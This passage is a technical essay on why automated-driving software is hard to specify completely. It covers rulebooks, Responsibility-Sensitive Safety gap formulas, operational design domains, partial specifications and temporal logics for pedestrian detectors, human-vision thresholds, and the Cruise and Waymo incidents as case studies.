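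So the number of rules is a practical obstacle that engineers could overcome. General duties are a harder problem. The German regulations begin by requiring constant caution and mutual consideration. This duty covers whatever the specific rules omit, so no list of specific rules can state everything it requires. Britain's standard of the "careful and competent" driver is similarly open-ended.

Even a fully formalised traffic code would be a partial specification, because it usually lets a car either overtake or stay behind. A complete specification would also need a way to choose among legal paths, and to choose a path when none is legal.

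### Ranking the rules

Suppose a broken-down van blocks a car's lane and the centre line is solid. The car can wait behind the van, perhaps for hours, or cross the line illegally. Censi and colleagues handle this with a rulebook, a set of rules with priorities among them. Each rule scores every possible outcome by how badly it violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible.

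An outcome $x$ is at least as good as an outcome $y$ if every disadvantage of $x$ is outweighed by an advantage under a more important rule. Formally, with $r' > r$ meaning that $r'$ has the higher priority,

$$x \lesssim y \iff \forall r:\; r(y) < r(x) \Rightarrow \exists\, r' > r:\; r'(x) < r'(y)$$

Their example has four paths past an obstacle:

| Path | Blocked | Crosses lane boundary | Too close to obstacle | Length |
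|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b | no | no | yes | second shortest |
| c | no | yes | no | second longest |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

Suppose getting past the obstacle has the highest priority and a short path the lowest, with lane keeping and clearance between them but not ranked against each other. Then path b beats a, c beats d, and d beats a, but the rulebook doesn't rank b against c. It is therefore a partial specification, which Censi and colleagues regard as an advantage because it leaves developers free where the choice doesn't matter.

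A developer can resolve this by adding a priority between the two rules. The order from best to worst is b, c, d, a if lane keeping outranks clearance, and c, d, b, a if clearance outranks lane keeping. The team tried both versions with the planner for its Renault Zoe test platform, and the planned path stayed in the lane when lane keeping ranked higher and crossed the boundary when clearance did. Once every rule is ranked, the rulebook determines a best outcome in every situation, apart from ties. For planning, this is about as close to a complete specification as one can reasonably expect.

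But a specification completed this way can be arbitrary, because two exact rulebooks can lead to different crashes. In another experiment, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of the car, which was travelling at 9.5 m/s, and the planner could not avoid both. With a single rule against collisions, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before hitting the vehicle there. With a separate, higher-ranked rule against collisions that would be the car's fault, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. Censi and colleagues think that public debate and regulation, not engineers, should settle such priorities.

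A more basic difficulty is that a rulebook ranks outcomes, which include the movements of everyone else on the road, while the car chooses only its own path. To know which outcome a path will lead to, the car has to predict what the others will do, and the rulebook doesn't specify how to do that.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

One alternative to predicting what other drivers will do is to agree on what each driver may assume about the others. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Its rules cover keeping a distance, cutting in, giving way, taking care where the view is limited, and avoiding a crash whenever the car can do so without causing another. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), the aim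 is that there would be no accidents if all cars followed the rules.

The rule for following another car imagines the worst behaviour that the model allows. The front car brakes as hard as it can. For a response time $\rho$ the rear car doesn't react and even accelerates, and after that it brakes only moderately. The required gap is

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2 b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_{max}}$$

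where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $a$ is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time, $b_{min}$ is the braking it is sure to apply afterwards, and $b_{max}$ is the hardest braking of the front car. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Take both cars at 20 m/s, with $\rho$ = 1 s, $a$ = 2 m/s², $b_{min}$ = 4 m/s² and $b_{max}$ = 8 m/s².

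- During the response time the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s.
- It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop, which makes 81.5 metres in all.
- The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres.

The gap must cover the difference, 56.5 metres. A program can calculate this exactly. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that cars obeying the RSS rule for driving in line never collide, and then extends this guarantee from the formal model to program code.

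The proof holds within the model, so its value on the road depends on the numbers the model assumes. If the rear car can count on braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap falls from 56.5 to 36.3 metres. Suppose an engineer chose 6, but the road is wet and the rear car manages only 4. The rear car follows the rule by keeping a gap of 36.3 metres, but if the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car still hits it at about 46 km/h.

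Cautious values also reduce road capacity. If cars are 5 metres long, a lane in which everyone keeps 56.5 metres at this speed carries about 1,170 cars an hour, against about 1,740 with the shorter gap. No finite value for $b_{max}$ covers every case. A front car that runs into a stationary lorry stops almost at once, and the car behind would then need nearly the full 81.5 metres. Under RSS, a driver is not reasonably required to expect this. That may be right, but it is a judgment about acceptable risk. As Maierhofer and colleagues point out, RSS is not based on national law, so the authority for such judgments has to come from elsewhere.

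IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to consider in common situations, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake or how fast a pedestrian may walk. This helps because a developer can no longer forget one of these assumptions or hide it in the code. But the standard doesn't fix the values, so developers or regulators still have to choose them.

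The formula relies on perception for the gap and the front car's speed. If perception overestimates that speed by 2 m/s, the required gap falls from 56.5 metres to 51.3. If perception misses the car altogether, the rule never applies, because the software has no second car to put into the formula. RSS makes a large part of planning checkable but leaves the rest of the problem to the learned components.

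### More steps between the goal and the pixels

In *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bergenhem, Johansson and colleagues (2015) propose closing that remaining gap by refining requirements down to the level of perception in smaller steps. They describe a growing "semantic gap" between one level of requirements and the next. Because the instructions for an automated car are partly implicit, it becomes harder to argue that the detailed requirements cover everything in the general one. They propose amending ISO 26262 to add more levels of refinement.

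For a pedestrian brake, the safety goal "do not hit pedestrians" might become "stop before reaching any pedestrian in the car's path", then "know the position of every pedestrian within stopping distance", and finally "report every person in the camera's view who is within 80 metres". Each step is small enough for an expert to challenge. An expert might ask about a person hidden behind a parked van, who is within stopping distance but not in the camera's view. Reviewers could easily overlook that omission if the specification went straight from the safety goal to the camera.

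The next step down still goes from "person" to an array of pixels, where the grounding problem remains. Extra levels improve the specification but do not complete it, because they divide only the part of the gap that people can describe in words.

Later work from Sweden supports this cautious reading. ESPLANADE, a project on safety arguments for automated vehicles, ran from 2017 to 2020, with Volvo and the research institute RISE among its partners. Its final report (Warg, 2020) sets the same goal of dividing the argument into pieces simple enough for a domain expert to review. It calls formal support for such checks "very hard", partly because a requirement gets some of its meaning from the component that has to fulfil it. For example, "Report every person" means something different for a camera than for a radar. The project produced methods for structuring the argument but didn't claim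 that they were complete.

*Defining Autonomous Functions Using Iterative Hazard Analysis and Requirements Refinement* identifies a related weakness at the highest level of the specification. ISO 26262 lets engineers analyse each function separately because the driver is responsible for everything else. Without a driver, there can be tasks that no function covers, even if each function is fully specified. The paper therefore proposes repeated hazard analysis of all the functions together.

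### Restricting where the car drives

Engineers can avoid much of the open world's difficulty by restricting the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. Restricting the domain strengthens the precondition *pre*, so fewer inputs are legal and the specification has to cover fewer cases. The nine interstate rules are manageable because interstates have no crossroads or oncoming traffic.

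However, the car must be able to detect whether the restriction is met. If it wrongly detects that *pre* holds, the postcondition offers no protection. Limits on the time of day are easy to check with a clock, and limits on which roads the car may use are easy to check with a map and satellite positioning. "No dense fog" is harder to check, and "no roadworks" requires the software to recognise roadworks, which brings back the problem of categories.

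Warg describes how a truck in ESPLANADE was supposed to behave at the edge of its operating domain. The system drives on the highway and constantly checks that the truck is inside the domain and will remain there. When it detects that the truck is about to leave the domain, because of an obstruction or the weather, it asks the user to take over. If the user doesn't respond, the truck slows to a standstill in its lane. This rule is clear, but it needs warning time, and a sudden fog bank gives only seconds where a gradual change in the light may give minutes. The fallback also creates a hazard by leaving a stationary truck in a motorway lane.

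Engineers can replace some vague boundaries with rules. The speed rule of Maierhofer and colleagues requires the car to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. The permitted speed falls as fog thickens, so the software doesn't need a threshold between mist and fog. It only needs an estimate of how far the car can see, but when a sensor detects nothing, the road may be empty or the sensor may be missing objects that are there.

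A domain can also exclude something without preventing it from appearing. Pedestrians are banned from German motorways, but a driver whose car has broken down may be standing on one. A designer who leaves out pedestrian detection because the domain has no pedestrians is assuming that people will stay off the motorway, which the car can't enforce. Restricting the domain reduces the number of such encounters, but the size of the reduction has to be measured, and the restriction doesn't supply the missing definition for the encounters that remain.

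### Asking for more so as to define less

Engineers can instead strengthen the requirement so that it no longer contains the word that is hard to define. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of replacing "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" with "detect obstacles within 10 meters". The second requirement is stronger, because a system that detects all obstacles also detects all pedestrians, but it is easier to specify. Lidar or radar and ordinary signal processing can find solid objects without identifying them.

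They make this a required check at the start of development. Before using machine learning, engineers must assess whether a programmed component could acceptably meet the safety requirement. If it could, they must program it. This is typically the case when engineers can specify the requirement completely. If a component has several requirements, engineers should consider splitting it. For example, they could program obstacle detection and use machine learning only to classify pedestrians.

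The gate is sensible because it limits the unspecified part of the system to where it is needed. It also requires developers who want to use learning to justify it. But much depends on the meaning of "acceptably", and the consequences of needless braking determine whether a stronger requirement is acceptable.

SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, has to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Replacing "pedestrian" with "obstacle" requires the car to brake for more things, which violates the original "only if" condition. The car now brakes for a cardboard box and, with a poor sensor, for drink cans and gully covers. This is dangerous on a motorway because the car behind may be unable to stop in time. In the German recordings, more than a third of the vehicles were at some point too close to the car ahead to stop safely if it braked hard, even with the group's generous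 assumptions about braking and reaction time.

The substitution works better at low speed. A shuttle bus travelling at 20 km/h can stop gently, at 2 m/s², within 8 metres, and its passengers will tolerate a stop for a plastic bag. At 70 km/h the same gentle stop takes 95 metres, so a car that starts braking closer to the obstacle has to brake harder. Restricting the domain and strengthening the requirement therefore support each other. The best practical case for a complete specification combines them in a slow vehicle on a known route that stops for anything solid in its way.

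Even then, some tasks require the vehicle to identify an obstacle's category. Salay and Czarnecki mention a car that can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to distinguish which is a person. A more ordinary example is predicting movement. A litter bin and a child at the kerb may both be solid and stationary, but the child may step into the road. A vehicle that treats them alike must either slow down for every bin or pass the child at full speed.

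### A collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and came to a stop. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph before stopping again, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' order suspending Cruise's permits.

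Cruise explained the manoeuvre the following month in a recall report to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over out of traffic, as it was designed to do after a side impact, when the car should have stayed where it was.

The car followed a reasonable rule, which was to clear the road after a minor collision. A rulebook that put human safety first would have ranked blocking a lane above dragging a person, but this would not have helped because the software did not register that anyone was under the car. Obstacle detection would not have been enough either, because a car's outward-facing sensors cannot easily detect an object beneath the floor. A narrower domain would have helped only if it had excluded city streets.

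The missing information was available a few seconds earlier, when the woman was in front of the car. Engineers could have required the car to remain stationary after any collision in which a person might have been involved, until someone had checked. This requirement needs no exact definition of a pedestrian, because "might have been" can include every doubtful case. A car that followed it would occasionally block a lane. Cruise estimated in the recall report that, without the software update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, test drives are unlikely to reveal that the requirement is missing.

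### Stopping for a school bus

The rule on school buses is about as clear as traffic law gets, and it does not depend on what counts as a pedestrian. In Texas, a driver who meets or overtakes a school bus with its signals flashing must stop before reaching it. The driver may go on only when the bus starts moving again, the bus driver waves the car past, or the signals stop flashing. Traffic on the other side of a divided road is exempt.

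In September 2025 a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. According to its summary, the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side, past the extended stop arm. In Austin, Texas, the school district counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses between the start of the school year and 20 November, five of them after Waymo said it had updated its software. Waymo recalled the software in December. In January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation into the Austin cases.

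Waymo's engineers very likely knew the law. Manas and colleagues describe a research system that looks up the relevant law when it approaches a school bus with flashing lights and has a language model conclude that the car should stop. This solves the easy half of the problem, because the system has already recognised the bus and its lights. Waymo explained that in the Atlanta case, the flashing lights and the stop sign were not visible from the angle at which its car approached. If so, the rule applied, but the car could not detect that it did.

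A stronger requirement would deal with that by making the car treat every stationary school bus as if its signals were on until it has detected that they are off. The car would then sometimes wait for an empty bus parked at the roadside, and engineers would need another rule for when it should stop waiting. The Austin school district suggested narrowing the domain instead, by asking Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the hours when buses collect and drop off children, until the software was fixed. A car needs only a clock to check whether it is inside that domain. Waymo didn't agree to the request, which would have suspended its service for several hours every school day.

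## Which parts of a driving function can be specified?

The law on school buses was clear, but Waymo's car could not detect that it applied. Engineers therefore also need rules for detection, even when they have no full definition of what the car must detect. Salay and Czarnecki list several possible kinds of rule. A pedestrian detector $F$, which outputs "yes" or "no" for a camera image $I$, can illustrate most of them.

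### Conditions for "yes" and conditions for "no"

A sufficient condition $C_{suf}$ picks out images for which the answer has to be "yes":

$$I \vDash C_{suf} \;\Rightarrow\; F(I) = yes$$

Salay and Czarnecki's example is $Ped1$, the standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs. A necessary condition $C_{nec}$ is one that every pedestrian meets:

$$F(I) = yes \;\Rightarrow\; I \vDash C_{nec}$$

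The paper's example, $Ped2$, requires the object to be less than 8 feet (2.44 metres) tall, so the detector must answer "no" for anything taller. When an object meets $Ped2$ but not $Ped1$, either answer is permitted, and the detector's training determines which it gives.

| Object | Meets *Ped1* | Meets *Ped2* | Permitted answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult standing at the kerb | yes | yes | yes | yes |
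| Lamp post | no | no | no | no |
| Person in a wheelchair | no | yes | yes or no | yes |
| Mannequin | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Person on stilts | yes | no | none | yes |

The last two rows are counterexamples. A mannequin has all the required parts, so $Ped1$ isn't sufficient. A person on stilts is a pedestrian over 8 feet tall, so $Ped2$ isn't necessary. Salay and Czarnecki allow for such exceptions by stating that both examples hold with high likelihood. Stilts are rare, but a child waving from her father's shoulders can also reach 8 feet, and Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8 feet 11 inches tall.

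The two conditions also contradict each other for the person on stilts, because $Ped1$ permits only "yes" and $Ped2$ permits only "no". No detector can satisfy both. A partial specification must allow at least one output for every legal input, so the two conditions together don't form a valid one. Engineers can make them consistent by adding the height limit to $Ped1$, but the detector must then answer "no" for the person on stilts, which is wrong.

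A false sufficient condition makes the car brake for a mannequin, while a false necessary condition makes it ignore a person. Engineers can make $Ped2$ safer by raising the limit to 12 feet, but it then excludes fewer objects. They can narrow $Ped1$ by requiring the figure to move, but then it no longer covers someone waiting at the kerb. They can also add sufficient conditions, such as one for a person seated between two large wheels.

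$Ped2$ is easier to check than $Ped1$ because height is a physical measurement and "leg" is not. A camera alone can't determine height, since a 1.8-metre person 20 metres away looks as tall as a 2.7-metre object 30 metres away. Lidar or radar can supply the missing distance.

The simulated emergency brake SMIRK has a different kind of necessary condition. Borg and colleagues require its detector to reject input unlike the training data, so an input must in effect resemble that data to be accepted as a pedestrian. This way nobody has to describe a pedestrian in words, but a real person who looks unlike the training figures can fail the condition.

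### Changes that should not matter

An invariant is a change $g$ to the image that must leave the answer unchanged:

$$F(g(I)) = F(I)$$

Salay and Czarnecki's main example of an invariant is that moving the content of the image one pixel to the right should not change the answer. They also mention changes in snow, lighting, season and clutter. Engineers can write an invariant without defining a pedestrian, and they can test it without knowing the correct answer for the original image.

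Invariants also constrain cases that $Ped1$ and $Ped2$ leave open. For example, a detector could answer "yes" or "no" to an image of a wheelchair user and to a copy shifted by one pixel, which gives four possible pairs of answers. The invariant allows only two of them, "yes" to both or "no" to both, but doesn't determine which is right.

The one-pixel rule can't hold for every image. SMIRK's images are 752 pixels wide. If software fills the gap on the left with black after each shift, 752 shifts turn any image black. A detector that obeyed the rule at every step would have to give the same answer to every image. The rule therefore needs a precondition, such as that the pedestrian stays entirely within the frame. The amount of snow needs a limit too, because enough of it hides the pedestrian. Engineers could base that limit on how much snow people can see through.

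Whether the invariant holds also depends on what moves. In words, Salay and Czarnecki describe it as moving the pedestrian to another position in the image. Elsewhere they suggest a rule that a pedestrian can't be in a shop window, because the figure may be a mannequin. If software cuts a woman from the pavement in a picture and pastes her behind a shop window, the invariant requires the answer to stay "yes", but the shop-window rule requires "no". Their formal example avoids this conflict because it shifts the whole picture, including the window.

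An invariant is also specific to a particular function. Moving a pedestrian from the pavement into the car's lane should change what the planner does, but not whether the detector reports a pedestrian.

An equivariant is more general. It links a change $g$ in the input to a matching change $g'$ in the output:

$$F(g(I)) = g'(F(I))$$

Suppose the detector returns a box around the pedestrian, with its left edge at pixel $x$ and a width of $w$ pixels. If software mirrors an image 752 pixels wide, the left edge must move to $752 - x - w$. A box 50 pixels wide at pixel 100 should reappear at pixel 602. An invariant is an equivariant for which $g'$ changes nothing. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a complete specification already implies all its equivariants, so writing them down separately adds information only when the specification is partial.

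### Populations, outlines and surroundings

Engineers may also know facts about pedestrians as a group, such as the probability distribution of their heights, which is one of Salay and Czarnecki's examples. Such a distribution can give reason to doubt a large set of answers, though it can't show that any single answer is wrong. Suppose 15 per cent of the pedestrians in a district are children, and a detector reports 1,000 pedestrians there, only 50 of them child-sized. The expected number is 150, with a standard deviation of about 11 if the detections are independent. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, so either the detector misses children or the 15 per cent figure doesn't apply where and when the car drove.

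Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives another such constraint. About 80 per cent of the detections that a model makes with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

A pattern-based constraint is an outline that every pedestrian must fit into. It works like a necessary condition and has the same weakness. An outline that fits tightly around a walking adult excludes a pedestrian carrying a ladder, and widening it to fit the ladder leaves a constraint that excludes very little.

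Contextual constraints concern the surroundings. For example, a pedestrian who matters to the car must be within a certain distance of the road, which the software can check with a map and a position. The shop-window rule is harder to apply because the software has to recognise shop windows. If it mistakes a bus shelter for a shop, the rule suppresses the correct detection of someone waiting behind the glass, who may be about to step into the road.

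### From one frame to the next

A car's detector processes video, so its reports should be consistent from one frame to the next. In the Tempe crash, the software kept changing its label for the woman crossing the road. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) use that crash in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* to argue for formal requirements on perception over time. They introduce Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which extends an earlier language, Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL). Engineers can use TQTL to compare an object's class and the detector's confidence across frames. STPL adds comparisons of the areas that objects occupy.

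Rules in these logics apply to the detector's output, which is a list of objects, each with an identity number, a class, a confidence and a bounding box. "Pedestrian" is just a label in that list, so nobody has to define it to check the rule.

One of their requirements is that an object must not vanish. Every object in a frame must still exist in the next two frames, provided they come within a second. With shorter names, and $New(a)$ as an abbreviation for one part, their formula is

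$$
\begin{aligned}
& \Box\, \forall a@x.\; \big( New(a) \Rightarrow \Box\,((\mathcal{F} - x \le 2 \wedge \tau - x \le 1) \Rightarrow \exists b.\; b = a)\big) \\
& \text{where } New(a) \equiv \odot_w \forall c.\; c \neq a
\end{aligned}
$$

- $\Box$ means "in this frame and every later one", like the $G$ in the rule on following distance.
- $\forall a@x$ takes each object $a$ in the current frame in turn and stores the current moment as $x$.
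- $New(a)$ means that the object has just appeared. In its definition, $\odot_w$ means "in the previous frame", and $\forall c.\; c \neq a$ requires that no object there had the same identity number. The $w$ stands for "weak" and makes the condition true in the first frame of a recording, which has no previous frame.
- $\tau - x \le 1$ means that at most one second has passed since $x$, and $\mathcal{F} - x \le 2$ that at most two frames have. (This $\mathcal{F}$ is the current frame number and has nothing to do with the detector $F$.)
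- $\exists b.\; b = a$ means that an object with the original number is on the list.

The formula therefore requires a newly appeared object to stay on the list for the next two frames. It is weaker than the requirement in words, because an object that has lasted three frames can vanish in the fourth without violating the formula. Engineers could fix this by deleting the condition about the previous frame, but then every pedestrian who walks out of the picture would violate the formula.

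*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule for objects away from the edges of the image: if the detector reports one with a confidence above 0.8, it must also have reported that object in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. This is a useful check for phantom objects, but a good detector can break the rule when a child runs out from behind a parked van.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues tried their formulas on six frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. A neural network detected the objects, and the team added the identity numbers by hand, noting that some objects were not tracked correctly. The data violated the rule against vanishing because pedestrian number 4 in the first frame is missing from the second. But the second frame contains a pedestrian of almost the same size 16 pixels further to the right, numbered 3, so the person probably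 never vanished. The box originally numbered 3 did disappear (it may have been the body of a nearby cyclist, detected twice), but the formula didn't detect this because the number had been reused. A violation can therefore come from the detector or from the numbering, and a real disappearance can go unnoticed.

They also have a more careful rule for disappearances: if the detector is confident about an object away from the edges of the image and the object is gone in the next frame, another object must be hiding it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues used this rule to check KITTI's own labels and found inconsistencies in 17 of 21 recordings. In one recording of 390 images, the tool took less than two seconds to find three frames in which a car's "largely occluded" label didn't fit the other labels. The annotators' errors in grading occlusion are less serious than missing a pedestrian, but the tool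 found them without a second set of labels for comparison.

Rules about time often have to be loosened before a reasonable detector can meet them. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest requiring an object to keep its class in four frames out of five, rather than in every frame. *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* proposes that a detected cyclist must stay classified as a cyclist for five frames, unless the detector finds a pedestrian within 40 pixels of where the cyclist was. This looser rule is fine for a car that treats cyclists and pedestrians alike, but it would have been less useful for Uber's software, which predicted different paths for different classes.

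The right threshold can also depend on the hardware's frame rate. Balakrishnan and colleagues require an object's boxes in consecutive frames to overlap by at least 30 per cent. If the car isn't turning, a pedestrian 60 centimetres wide breaks this rule by moving more than 42 centimetres sideways between frames. At 25 frames per second, that means moving faster than 10.5 m/s, which only elite sprinters can do. At five frames per second, a jogger moving sideways faster than 2.1 m/s breaks the rule.

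### Rules that are only usually true

Most of these rules have exceptions, but a partial specification is supposed to hold for every legal input. If engineers prove that a detector always obeys $Ped1$, they also prove that it classifies mannequins as people, so a perfect detector would fail the check.

One remedy is to narrow the precondition until the rule has no known exceptions. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) lists what a description of the concept "pedestrian" may need to cover, including pose, movement, activity, lighting, clothing, how much of the person is hidden, and how crowded the street is. Similarly, according to Burton, engineers have to add to the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" the distance at which detection must work and the number of consecutive errors the car can tolerate before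 it does something unsafe. Each added condition removes some exceptions, but the rule then covers fewer situations.

The alternative is to accept exceptions and limit how often they may occur. Burton starts with a safety contract, in which the output must meet a set of guarantees $G$ whenever the input meets a set of assumptions $A$. Because nobody can prove this for all inputs to a realistic system, he also gives a version with probabilities:

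$$P\big(G(I, F(I)) \,\big|\, A(I)\big) \ge AC$$

Here $AC$ is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability that the guarantees hold. Suppose that 99.9 per cent of the figures on a route that meet $Ped1$ are people, and that the detector answers "yes" to 99 per cent of them. Then it is right about at least 98.9 per cent of the figures. Even if it answered "yes" to every one, as $Ped1$ requires, it would be right about only 99.9 per cent.

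Burton cautions that nobody can fully describe how often each input occurs in traffic, so any failure rate is an approximation. An average also hides repeated errors. A mannequin outside a clothes shop can cause the same needless braking every time the car passes, yet hardly affect the average failure rate for the whole route. Burton's guarantees can therefore include limits on how errors are distributed, such as a maximum number of consecutive errors.

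Raymond Reiter's default logic (1980) handles rules with exceptions by letting a conclusion hold unless there is evidence against it. A standing figure with a head and limbs would count as a pedestrian unless the software has established that it is behind shop glass. This removes the contradiction between $Ped1$ and the shop-window rule, but the software must then correctly determine whether the figure is behind glass.

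### What counts as a specification language

Salay and Czarnecki don't insist that engineers write these rules in logic. They ask for four properties instead.

- **Abstraction.** The specification has to represent a large, possibly infinite, set of cases.
- **Formal meaning.** It has to be exactly defined which cases belong to the set.
- **Interpretability.** A person who examines the specification has to be able to grasp the limits of the set.
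- **Automated reasoning.** A computer has to be able to answer questions about the specification, such as whether two of its conditions can conflict.

$Ped2$ has all four if a sensor measures height. $Ped1$ in first-order logic lacks a complete formal meaning because nobody has defined "leg". The Deformable Part Model eases this grounding problem because software can match the model's adjustable body parts to pixels.

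Interpretability is the most important of the four requirements, since a trained neural network could arguably meet the other three. The network covers a vast set of images, it is an exact mathematical function, and software can answer some questions about it. Without the interpretability requirement, a detector could serve as its own specification. But the requirement is vague. Salay and Czarnecki want people to have "a high degree of confidence" in what the specification covers, and they don't propose a way to measure this.

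*Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (2022) offers another answer to the grounding problem, which is to take the meaning of the words from the network under test. Its example is the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person:

$$IsBodyPart(p) \;\rightarrow\; \exists q:\; Is_{person}(q) \wedge CloseBy(p, q)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are positions in the image. The network's output determines where there is a person, while a separate analysis searches the network's internal activations for patterns that correspond to arms, heads and other body parts. The result is a degree of truth rather than true or false. The rule can expose cases where the activations indicate an arm but the output shows no person nearby. But if the activations don't indicate the arm at all, the rule has nothing to check.

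### How strong is "strongest"?

Salay and Czarnecki would require engineers to write the strongest partial specification they can, meaning the one that leaves the least for machine learning to define. One specification is stronger than another if it excludes every output the other excludes and at least one more.

The strongest correct specification would be the complete one, which nobody can write, so there is no clear point at which the requirement is met. A reviewer can show that a specification is too weak by finding a true rule that it lacks, but no one can show that every such rule has been found. Strengthening a specification can also easily make it false. Lowering the limit in $Ped2$ from 8 feet to 7 makes it stronger but incorrect, because some basketball players are taller than 7 feet.

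It would make more sense to judge rules by the hazards they prevent. Salay and Czarnecki take a similar approach to training and test data, where they want better coverage of high-risk inputs, but their definition of "strongest" doesn't mention risk. Engineers could satisfy it with many rules that are easy to write but matter little. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) observes that robustness to small input changes has a natural mathematical form, while the high-level properties an application needs are harder to capture. One participant in the interview study *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) similarly thought it hard to write precise specifications for every function in the driving software. Their team instead had high-level metrics for things like safety and comfort, which the participant considered very different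 from a traditional specification.

### Contracts and partial oracles

Partial specifications are much older than learned components. In the 1980s the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer developed design by contract, in which each routine has a precondition that its caller must meet and a postcondition that the routine guarantees. A contract for a square-root routine might require a non-negative number $x$ and guarantee a result $y$ with $y^2 = x$. This specification is partial because it permits both 2 and −2 when $x$ is 4, but excludes every other number.

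The comparison with driving is weakest at the precondition. If a program passes −4 to the square-root routine, the mistake is in the program, and a programmer can correct it. A detector gets its input from the street, which programmers don't control, so the car has to do something safe even when the input violates the precondition, such as when someone walks by on stilts.

Software testers have a related idea, the partial oracle. A test oracle is whatever they use to decide whether an output is correct. Elaine Weyuker pointed out in 1982 that many programs have no practical oracle, but that testers can often recognise a wrong output without knowing the right one. Rules for doing this are partial oracles. In *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues present TQTL as an alternative to comparing a detector's output with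 ground-truth labels. Avoiding labels is attractive because cars record far more video than people can label.

A partial oracle can reject an answer but can't confirm one. A detector that outputs "no" for every image satisfies $Ped2$, all the invariants and the rule against vanishing, and only $Ped1$ exposes it. A detector that finds everyone except wheelchair users satisfies $Ped1$ as well. The rule about heads and limbs might expose this detector if the network registers a head or an arm. Otherwise, someone has to think of wheelchair users and either write a condition for them or collect images of them.

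## Can a human driver serve as the missing specification?

Nobody can define a pedestrian completely, but most people recognise one at a glance. Engineers can use this ability as a standard by requiring the machine to do at least as well as a person on the same task. They then need to measure how well people do it, which is easier than writing a complete definition.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, use human judgment as the specification for image recognition. If a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the model's either. An invariant such as "snow should not change the answer" sets no limit on the amount of snow. This rule supplies one, because an experiment can measure how much snow people can see through.

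### Measuring what people can see through

The team first needed a measure of how much a change degrades an image for a human viewer. The settings of an image filter are a poor guide, since the same increase in brightness makes a dark photograph clearer and a bright one harder to read. Hu and colleagues therefore combined two existing measures of image quality. The visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR) is infinite if people cannot see the change at all. Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. It is 1 for a perfect copy, lower for a degraded one, and above 1 if the change improved the picture. If people can see the difference between an original $x$ and an altered version $x'$, and the alteration has not improved the picture, the visual change is

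$$\Delta_v(x, x') = 1 - VIF(x, x')$$

Invisible changes and improvements count as zero, and a change that destroys all the visual information counts as 1.

The team used a checklist of hazards in computer vision to choose eight ways of altering an image: frost, blur, random noise, JPEG compression, and changes to brightness, contrast and colour (two kinds). For each one, it used 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. About 2,000 people took part online. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, and the participant then said whether it showed a car. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

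Hu and colleagues then sorted the pairs by visual change and used a statistical test to find where people's performance began to drop. They did this once for accuracy, which gave a threshold $t_c$, and once for consistency between the answers to the original and the altered image, which gave a threshold $t_p$. For frost, $t_c$ was 0.84 and $t_p$ was 0.91. Each threshold leads to a requirement on the model $f$:

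- **Correctness-preservation.** On images with $\Delta_v \le t_c$, the model must be at least as accurate as on the originals.
- **Prediction-preservation.** On images with $\Delta_v \le t_p$, the model must keep its original answer at least as often as it does when the change is minimal.

A model's accuracy can stay the same while its predictions change. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly, and still labels 90 correctly after software adds frost, but gets a different ten wrong. Its accuracy is unchanged, but it has changed 20 of its answers. Similarly, in the human data, when the contrast changed, people's answers became less consistent from a visual change of 0.28, but their accuracy held up until 0.77. Prediction-preservation is also more practical to test, because nobody has to label the test images.

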